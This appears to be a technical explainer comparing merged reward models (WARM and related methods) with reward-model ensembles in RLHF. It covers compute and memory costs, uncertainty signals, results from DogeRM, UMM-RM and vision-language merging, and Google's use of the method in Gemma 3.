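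Merging saves a smaller share of the total time when the reward models train for longer. Ramé and colleagues trained each model on 1.28 million pairs, counting repeats. Training six 7B models for that long would take about 720 hours, and the 50 hours that merging saves in one run would be only 6% of the ensemble's total.

Peak memory during reward-model training is the same for both methods, because developers can train the members one after another. The ensemble needs more memory during reinforcement learning, when the reward model shares memory with the policy, a frozen copy of the original policy and a value network that predicts rewards. Training a network typically takes about 16 bytes per weight. If each network has 7 billion weights, the total is about 252 GB with a merged reward model and 322 GB with the ensemble, not counting memory for intermediate results. The extra 70 GB would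 nearly fill another processor with 80 GB of memory.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, tested ensembles of three 7B reward models. They used three separate models for best-of-N but could not do so for PPO, because an ensemble of separate models would have required loading several reward models during training.

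Fu and Xue (2025), in *UMM-RM*, timed smaller reward models, with 1.1 billion weights, on batches of 32 answers. A single model took 382 milliseconds per batch and an ensemble of four took 1,543, or 4.04 times as long, close to the expected factor of four. Training took about one hour for the single model and four for the ensemble. They did not time WARM, but its merged model should run as fast as a single one.

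### The share of a whole run

Scoring is only one part of reinforcement learning. *ReaL* (2024), a paper on making RLHF training faster, lists six model calls in each PPO iteration. The policy generates answers. The reward model, the value network and the frozen policy each process the answers once. Then the policy and the value network train on the results.

If all the networks have 7 billion weights and each batch is used for one update, these calls take about 140 billion operations per token with a merged reward model and 210 billion with an ensemble of six. Merging cuts the scoring operations by five sixths but the total by only a third. Some newer algorithms, such as GRPO, have no value network, as *RPEG* (2026) explains. With those algorithms, merging would cut the total by about 45%.

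Operation counts understate how long generation takes. A policy writes one token at a time and has to reread its weights from memory at each step, whereas a reward model processes a finished answer in one pass. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *RLHFSpec* that generation took more than 68.4% of the time in RLHF training.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives timing ranges for one PPO step with a 70B model on 64 processors. The table uses the midpoints of these ranges and assumes that an ensemble would run its six members one after another.

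| Part of the step | Merged reward model | Ensemble of six |
|---|---|---|
| Generating 128 answers | 37.5 s | 37.5 s |
| Scoring the answers | 6.5 s | 39 s |
| Running the frozen policy | 5 s | 5 s |
| Updating the policy | 10 s | 10 s |
| Copying the new weights | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Total | 60.5 s | 93 s |

Here merging would shorten the step by about 35%. An ensemble could avoid the delay by running its members at the same time on additional processors, but those processors cost money. Developers can also score finished answers while the policy is still generating others, which removes some of the delay but doesn't reduce the computation.

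Merging saves much less computation when the reward model is smaller than the policy. Suppose the reward models have 1 billion weights each, and the policy and value network have 8 billion each. By the same count, a run with an ensemble of six would take only about 7% more operations than a run with a merged model. The reward models in the WARM experiments were also smaller than the policy, so memory or the difficulty of serving several models at once may explain why the ensemble was limited to two members better than the number of operations does.

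### Costs that only merging has

A weak member does fairly little harm to an ensemble of M models, because it contributes only 1/M of the mean score. But a member with incompatible weights can make a merged model useless, so developers need labelled data to check the result and, ideally, to choose the members.

Ramé and colleagues trained ten models and ranked them on 92,000 labelled pairs. In the 7B example, training the four models left out of a merge of six would take 37 hours, and ranking all ten would take another 29. The total of 66 hours exceeds the 50 that merging saves in a single reinforcement-learning run. The pairs used for ranking would also nearly double the amount of labelling.

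A smaller check could use 5,000 pairs, which gives a standard error of 0.6 percentage points for an accuracy near 76%. That is precise enough to detect a failed merge but not to rank similar models. Scoring the pairs with ten models would take less than two hours.

Merging also requires every member to have the same architecture and pretrained starting point. A developer who already has several good reward models from different families can put their scores on a common scale and combine them with no new training. To merge, the developer would have to train a new set. Members with different pretraining also tend to make more varied errors, so the restriction affects quality as well as the amount of training needed.

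In return, a merged model is cheap to extend. If φ is the average of M members, adding a new member φₙ gives

new average = (M · φ + φₙ) / (M + 1).

This takes one more training run and leaves the scoring cost unchanged, while every new member makes an ensemble slower.

### The loss of the disagreement signal

An ensemble gives several scores for each answer, and the spread between them indicates how uncertain the reward is. Suppose six models score one answer between 0.9 and 1.1 and another between −2 and 4, with a mean of 1 for both. A merged model would score both answers at about 1, so its output wouldn't show that the second estimate is less certain. Ramé and colleagues list this as a limitation of WARM.

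Developers can use the spread in the members' scores to lower the reward where the members disagree. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring a reward model's uncertainty, describes how they can also discard answers with unreliable scores, or make better use of a labelling budget by sending labellers the most uncertain pairs.

Penalizing disagreement among the ensemble's members helped in the tests by Coste and colleagues, but Zhang and colleagues found little difference between a penalized score and the plain mean.

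A developer who merges the models can keep the members on disk and run them on a sample of the answers. In the example, scoring 5% of the answers with all six members would add 3 hours to the merged model's 10. Rising disagreement in the sample would be a sign that the policy is producing answers unlike those the reward models were trained on, but it could not correct the reward for each answer during training. Ramé and colleagues did not test this.

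### Cheaper ensembles

The comparison so far assumes that an ensemble consists of complete, separate networks. Its members can instead share most of their weights. Zhang and colleagues compare three designs, where P is the number of weights in the main network, or trunk, h the number in a scoring head and a the number in an adapter:

separate models: M(P + h)

shared trunk with several heads: P + Mh

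shared trunk with heads and adapters: P + Mh + Ma.

The adapters use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable matrices to a frozen network. They save memory but little computation, since each adapter changes the trunk's features and each member therefore needs its own pass through the network. *Soft Specialists* (2026) describes how to run all the members in one batch, which makes better use of the processor but does not remove the extra passes. With adapters of about 40 million weights, six 7B members compare as follows:

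| Method | Memory for weights | Operations per token | Gives disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged model | 14 GB | 14 billion | No |
| Shared trunk, six heads | 14 GB | 14 billion | Yes, between heads only |
| Shared trunk, six adapters | 14.5 GB | about 84 billion | Yes |
| Six separate models | 84 GB | 84 billion | Yes |

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, tested the least resource-intensive of these ensembles. They trained one trunk of 1.3 billion weights with three linear heads and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward. The policy also had 1.3 billion weights, the gold model had 6.7 billion, and 25% of the labels were noisy. Averaged over three random seeds, the policy's gold score was similar to that of a policy trained with three separate reward models. Both ensembles reduced overoptimization compared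 with a single reward model.

The shared model also needed less training. It took one pass through the preference data, while each separate model took three, for a total of nine. With only one pass each, the separate models did not prevent overoptimization. Ahmed and colleagues report large savings in memory and time but give no measurements of either.

Taking the lowest score was essential to this design. With linear heads on a shared trunk, the mean of the scores is exactly the score from the mean of the heads' weights:

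(v₁ᵀz + … + v_Mᵀz) / M = ((v₁ + … + v_M) / M)ᵀz,

where vᵢ is a head and z the trunk's features. A mean ensemble of this kind is therefore the same as a single reward model with an averaged head. Only a rule that uses the differences between the heads, such as taking the minimum, makes it more than that.

The heads may also agree too often, because they all use the same features. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier work in which disagreement between such heads was only weakly related to the model's errors. Zhang and colleagues introduced adapters to make the members more varied, and the adapters gave the best results in their PPO tests. Their advantage over a shared trunk on MT-Bench was small, at 4.35 against 4.20 out of 10, with an uncertainty of about 0.1 on each score.

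*RewardUQ* compared four methods: 20 small heads on a frozen trunk, eight adapters, random dropout, and a Bayesian linear head. No method was best in every case. The small heads and the Bayesian head, which both use a frozen trunk, did well when the trunk had already been trained as a reward model, but did worse than adapters and dropout when it was a general language model. The paper measured accuracy and uncertainty on fixed test pairs and did not test the methods in reinforcement learning.

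The Bayesian head is of particular interest for merging, because it estimates uncertainty from a single network:

uncertainty = √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

The matrix H summarizes how the features of preferred and rejected answers differ in the training pairs. The uncertainty is large when an answer's features point in directions that those pairs rarely covered. With 4,096-dimensional features, the calculation takes about 34 million operations per answer, which is negligible next to 14 billion per token. A merged reward model looks like a suitable base for such a head because its trunk is already trained for the task, but *RewardUQ* did not test a merged model.

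Related work on language models also suggests that estimating uncertainty need not require much more computation or memory. *POETS* (2026) trained an ensemble of policies with a shared trunk, using 7.7% more computation than training without the ensemble. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) needed 0.3% more training memory than ordinary LoRA, but took 52% longer to answer when it drew two samples to estimate uncertainty.

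Fu and Xue instead reduced the training that merging requires. Their method copies some layers of one network eight times, trains the copies together and averages them into a model of the original size. This took about two hours, compared with four for the ensemble, and the merged model ran as fast as a single model. They chose the proportions for the average using only 1,000 pairs from the existing training data. The best resulting policy won 22.0% of comparisons with the mean ensemble's policy, lost 17.6% and tied the rest.

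### Which method suits which budget

Wolf and colleagues found little difference in quality between merging, ensembling and using the latest reward model, so they concluded that the choice should depend on how much compute each requires. By that standard, merging suits developers who have large reward models, expect to score many answers, and have enough compute for several training runs beforehand. For one short reinforcement-learning run, training the reward models may take more compute than merging saves.

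Developers with a limited budget can also use a larger single model. In summarization tests by Eisenstein and colleagues, one reward model with 3 billion weights did better than an ensemble of five models that had 770 million weights each and the same pretraining. It also took fewer operations to run than the five smaller models together.

A full ensemble is practical when the reward models are much smaller than the policy, and it is the natural choice for developers who already have good models from different families. Adapters better suit developers who need to measure disagreement but lack the memory for separate models. If computation is also limited, developers can use several heads on one trunk, which add very little, but they should first check on labelled answers that the heads disagree more where the reward is wrong.

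## Where have merged reward models been used?

Meta averaged reward models while developing Llama 3 in 2024. Google later used merged reward models to train Gemma 3, a family of language models whose weights anyone can download. Researchers have also merged reward models with other kinds of network to give them knowledge of a subject or the ability to judge images.

### Google's Gemma models

Google's Gemma team used weight-averaged reward models to train Gemma 3, a family of models with 1 to 27 billion parameters (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). The team trained the models to imitate a larger model, then used reinforcement learning based on "improved versions" of WARM, WARP (which averages policies) and BOND (which trains a policy to imitate its own best-of-N answers). The rewards included scores from the reward models, which were trained on human feedback, as well as the results of running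 code and known correct answers to math problems.

The team does not disclose how many reward models it merged, how it chose them or how it improved WARM. Its ablations (experiments that change one component to measure its effect) cover attention layers, long inputs, the size of the larger model and image processing, but not merging.

Gemma 3 27B scored 1338 on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers, compared with 1220 for Gemma 2 27B. By the usual Elo formula, people would prefer the newer model about 66% of the time. But the architecture, the pretraining data and most of the later training also changed, so nobody outside Google can tell how much merging reward models contributed.

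Six of the seven WARM authors are among the contributors to both Gemma 2 and Gemma 4, so the adoption is not an independent endorsement either. It does show that developers found merging usable for a released model, with human labels and many kinds of task, whereas the original experiments used labels from a language model and a single task.

*Gemma 2* (2024) reports averaging policies from runs with different settings, citing WARP. It describes a single reward model about ten times as large as the policy and does not mention merging reward models. If the value network is as large as the policy, a PPO run with a prediction ensemble of six such reward models takes about 3.6 times as many operations as a run with one. That would be a strong reason to merge if Gemma 3's reward models were similarly large, but Google has not published their size.

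Two reports from 2026 leave it unclear whether Google still merges reward models. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a post-training approach similar to Gemma 3's, with an added mode in which the model reasons before it answers. It neither names nor cites WARM.

The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes translation models that Google's translation researchers built on Gemma 3 and trained with five rewards. One reward came from a general reward model adapted from the Gemma 3 setup, and the other four included a learned translation metric and a simple measure of overlapping characters. Rewards this different can only be combined through their scores. The report does not specify whether the general reward model was merged. If it was, TranslateGemma used a merged model as one member of a larger ensemble. The report gives no results without the general reward model.

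### Adding knowledge of a subject

WARM merges reward models that were all trained on the same task. In *DogeRM*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) instead merged a reward model with a language model that had not been trained to score answers. They wanted to avoid paying experts for preference labels when building a reward model that could judge math and code.

Their reward model and the subject models were all fine-tuned from LLaMA-2 7B. The merge is a weighted average,

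φ_merged = λ · φ_subject + (1 − λ) · φ_reward,

with λ = 0.35 in the main tests. The scoring head comes from the reward model alone, because the subject model has none.

The table shows accuracy on preference pairs from the benchmarks RewardBench and Auto-J Eval. The last column gives the share of school math problems from GSM8K for which the reward model picked a correct answer out of 16 candidates (best-of-16).

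| Reward model | RewardBench math | RewardBench code | Auto-J math | Auto-J code | GSM8K, best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.2% | 78.9% | 84.4% | 76.2% | 35.3% |
| Merged with MetaMath (math) | 79.6% | 85.7% | 87.5% | 79.8% | 40.7% |
| Merged with MAmmoTH (math) | 85.2% | 84.1% | 87.5% | 79.8% | 40.5% |
| Merged with a code model | 71.8% | 84.3% | 87.5% | 82.1% | not tested |

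Merging clearly helped on math, but subject knowledge may not explain all of the gain. On RewardBench code, merging with MetaMath, a math model, helped slightly more than merging with the code model. The main results don't include a merge with a general chat model, which would have shown how much merging with any capable model helps.

Better benchmark accuracy did not always lead to much better choices. With models based on Mistral 7B, merging raised accuracy on RewardBench math from 55% to 85%, but the GSM8K result only rose from 44.2% to 46.6%. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, the best-of-16 result stayed at 17.2% after merging with the code model. Lin, Li and colleagues attribute this to the policy, which rarely wrote a correct program for any reward model to choose.

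Merging also did not fix weaknesses outside the subject. The original reward model scored below chance on RewardBench's hard chat pairs (47.6%) and safety pairs (44.6%), and all three merged models scored slightly lower on both.

Choosing λ requires a small labelled set from the subject, so the researchers tested whether training on such a set would work better. Using the Auto-J math pairs to choose λ was more useful than fine-tuning the reward model on them, which left its GSM8K result almost unchanged at 35.2%.

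It is an open question whether merging shrinks the scores in WARM. In a related measurement on RewardBench code, the average score difference between preferred and rejected answers fell steadily as λ increased, although the merged model at λ = 0.35 ranked the answers more accurately than the original. A developer who used this model for reinforcement learning would probably need a smaller KL coefficient β. WARM's scores may shrink less because its members all have trained scoring heads.

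DogeRM has not been tested against overoptimization. Its best-of-16 evaluation corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 1.8, and Lin, Li and colleagues left reinforcement learning to future work.

### Judging images with preferences learned from text

Some models that accept images consist of a language model with an image encoder attached. If a text reward model started from the same language model, the two can be merged. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*, using Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and an 8B reward model, both derived from Llama 3.1 8B. They kept the vision model's image encoder and the reward model's scoring head, and merged the language layers that the two models share.

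Besides the weighted average, they tried task arithmetic, which adds up each model's changes since pretraining:

φ_merged = φ_pre + λ(φ_vision − φ_pre) + λ(φ_reward − φ_pre).

Setting λ = ½ gives the plain average, which keeps half of each model's changes. A larger λ keeps more of both models' changes. This matters when the models have learned different skills, because a plain average weakens each skill. Two other methods, TIES and DARE, remove some of the changes before merging. DARE drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

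VL-RewardBench contains pairs of answers to questions about images. For TextVQA, which consists of questions about text in images, the reward model picked the best of eight answers.

| Method | VL-RewardBench | TextVQA, best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0% | 48.2% |
| Image model as judge | 42.9% | 46.4% |
| Text reward model, without the image | 38.9% | 42.6% |
| Text reward model with a written description of the image | 43.8% | 43.2% |
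| Weighted average | 51.0% | 54.7% |
| Task arithmetic | 57.9% | 59.0% |
| TIES | 56.2% | 64.2% |
| DARE with task arithmetic | 59.7% | 58.8% |

On VL-RewardBench, all the merged models beat both of the models they were made from, but both of those original models did worse than random choice. The weighted average, the method closest to WARM's, scored only one point above chance. The better methods reached nearly 60%, which would still be a weak signal for training a policy. On MMMU-Pro, a harder set of exam questions with images, merging changed the results by only a few points, and the weighted average did slightly worse than random choice on the standard version.

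The merged models used the images. Without them, the model merged using DARE with task arithmetic fell from 59.7% to 44.5% on VL-RewardBench and from 58.8% to 36.2% on TextVQA. Li and colleagues tested only accuracy and best-of-8 sampling. They did not train a policy, so it is unknown whether the merged models would resist overoptimization.

### Training the members inside one network

Fu and Xue did train policies and look for overoptimization. In UMM-RM, their method of training copies of a layer together and then merging them, one of the eight copies (called experts) processes every word. A small router network chooses two, four or six of the other seven for each word. With α = 0.75, the layer's output during training is

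α · (output of the shared expert) + (1 − α) · (weighted mean of the chosen experts' outputs).

After training, the shared expert's weights make up 75% of the merged layer. The other seven experts divide the remaining 25% in proportions learned from preference pairs. Those proportions probably stayed close to equal, because they were trained for at most 200 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001. If this step used the Adam optimizer, as the rest of the training did, no two of them could differ by more than about 4%.

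Each of the seven then contributes about 3.6%, so UMM-RM does much less averaging than WARM. If the experts' errors were independent, this weighting would reduce the variance about as much as an equal average of 1.75 models.

The main test used PPO to train policies for 3,000 steps at β = 0.01. A 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same preference data supplied the gold score. With a single 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama reward model, the gold score rose early and then collapsed. The score peaked higher with UMM-RM and, although it also declined, stayed well above the score with the single model.

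The versions trained with four or six active experts also generally had higher gold scores than ensembles of four reward models and a WARM merge of three. The comparison with WARM appears only as a curve, and three is a small number of models for a WARM merge. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4.1 nano, the six-expert version's policy won 36.4% of the time against the single model's policy and lost 21.3%, with the rest tied. The four-expert version's policy won 11.8% of the time against the mean ensemble's policy and lost 17.1%.

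Fu and Xue also trained policies against the unmerged experts, which isolates the effect of merging better than the other tests here. With four active experts, the merged model gave a higher gold score earlier and held it fairly steady. With six, the merged model's gold score peaked higher but then declined, while the unmerged model's generally kept rising. Merging therefore did not consistently prevent overoptimization.

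The choice of α had a large effect. At α = 0.1, close to an equal average of all eight experts, the reward model's score rose late in training while the gold score fell. Of the four values tested, α = 0.5 gave the highest final gold score. These results do not show that equal averaging is harmful in general, because α also changes how the experts train. With a low α, each word depends mostly on the few experts the router selects, so a fixed average of all eight is a poor substitute.

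The accuracy results are hard to interpret because several single reward models did worse than chance. UMM-RM raised accuracy from 38.6% to 50.8% on one set of harmlessness pairs, which is only about chance. On helpfulness pairs, where the single model did well at 65.8%, UMM-RM's best result was 67.2%. Each test used 500 pairs, so each figure has a standard error of about 2 points.

### Merged judges and different groups of labellers

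Judges that write their verdicts in words can also be merged. *Prometheus 2* (2024) is an open judge model made by merging a network trained to grade single answers with one trained to compare two. As in DogeRM, the purpose was to combine skills rather than cancel errors. Such judges keep a language model's ordinary output layer, so merging them doesn't require matching a new scoring head.

Ramé and colleagues proposed merging reward models from different groups of labellers. Developers could then choose after training how much each group counts, much as with rewarded soups.

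Suppose 80% of the labels come from a group that prefers the shorter of two answers 90% of the time, and the other 20% from a group that prefers it 10% of the time. A single model trained on all the labels would learn a score difference of about 1.0 in favour of the shorter answer. Separate models for the two groups would learn differences of 2.2 and −2.2. If the merged model's score is close to the weighted mean of their scores, equal weights give a difference of 0, and weights of 80% and 20% give 1.3.

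However, the property that may help WARM against wrong labels could be a disadvantage here. Suppose only one of five groups cares about a certain quality, such as formal language. An ensemble of five reward models gives that quality a fifth of its full weight. In WARM's simplified theory, a merged model gives it only a twenty-fifth. Merging would thus reduce the influence of a minority's preference as if it were a labelling error. A developer who wants every group to count should compare the merged scores with the mean of the separate scores, especially on answers where the groups disagree.
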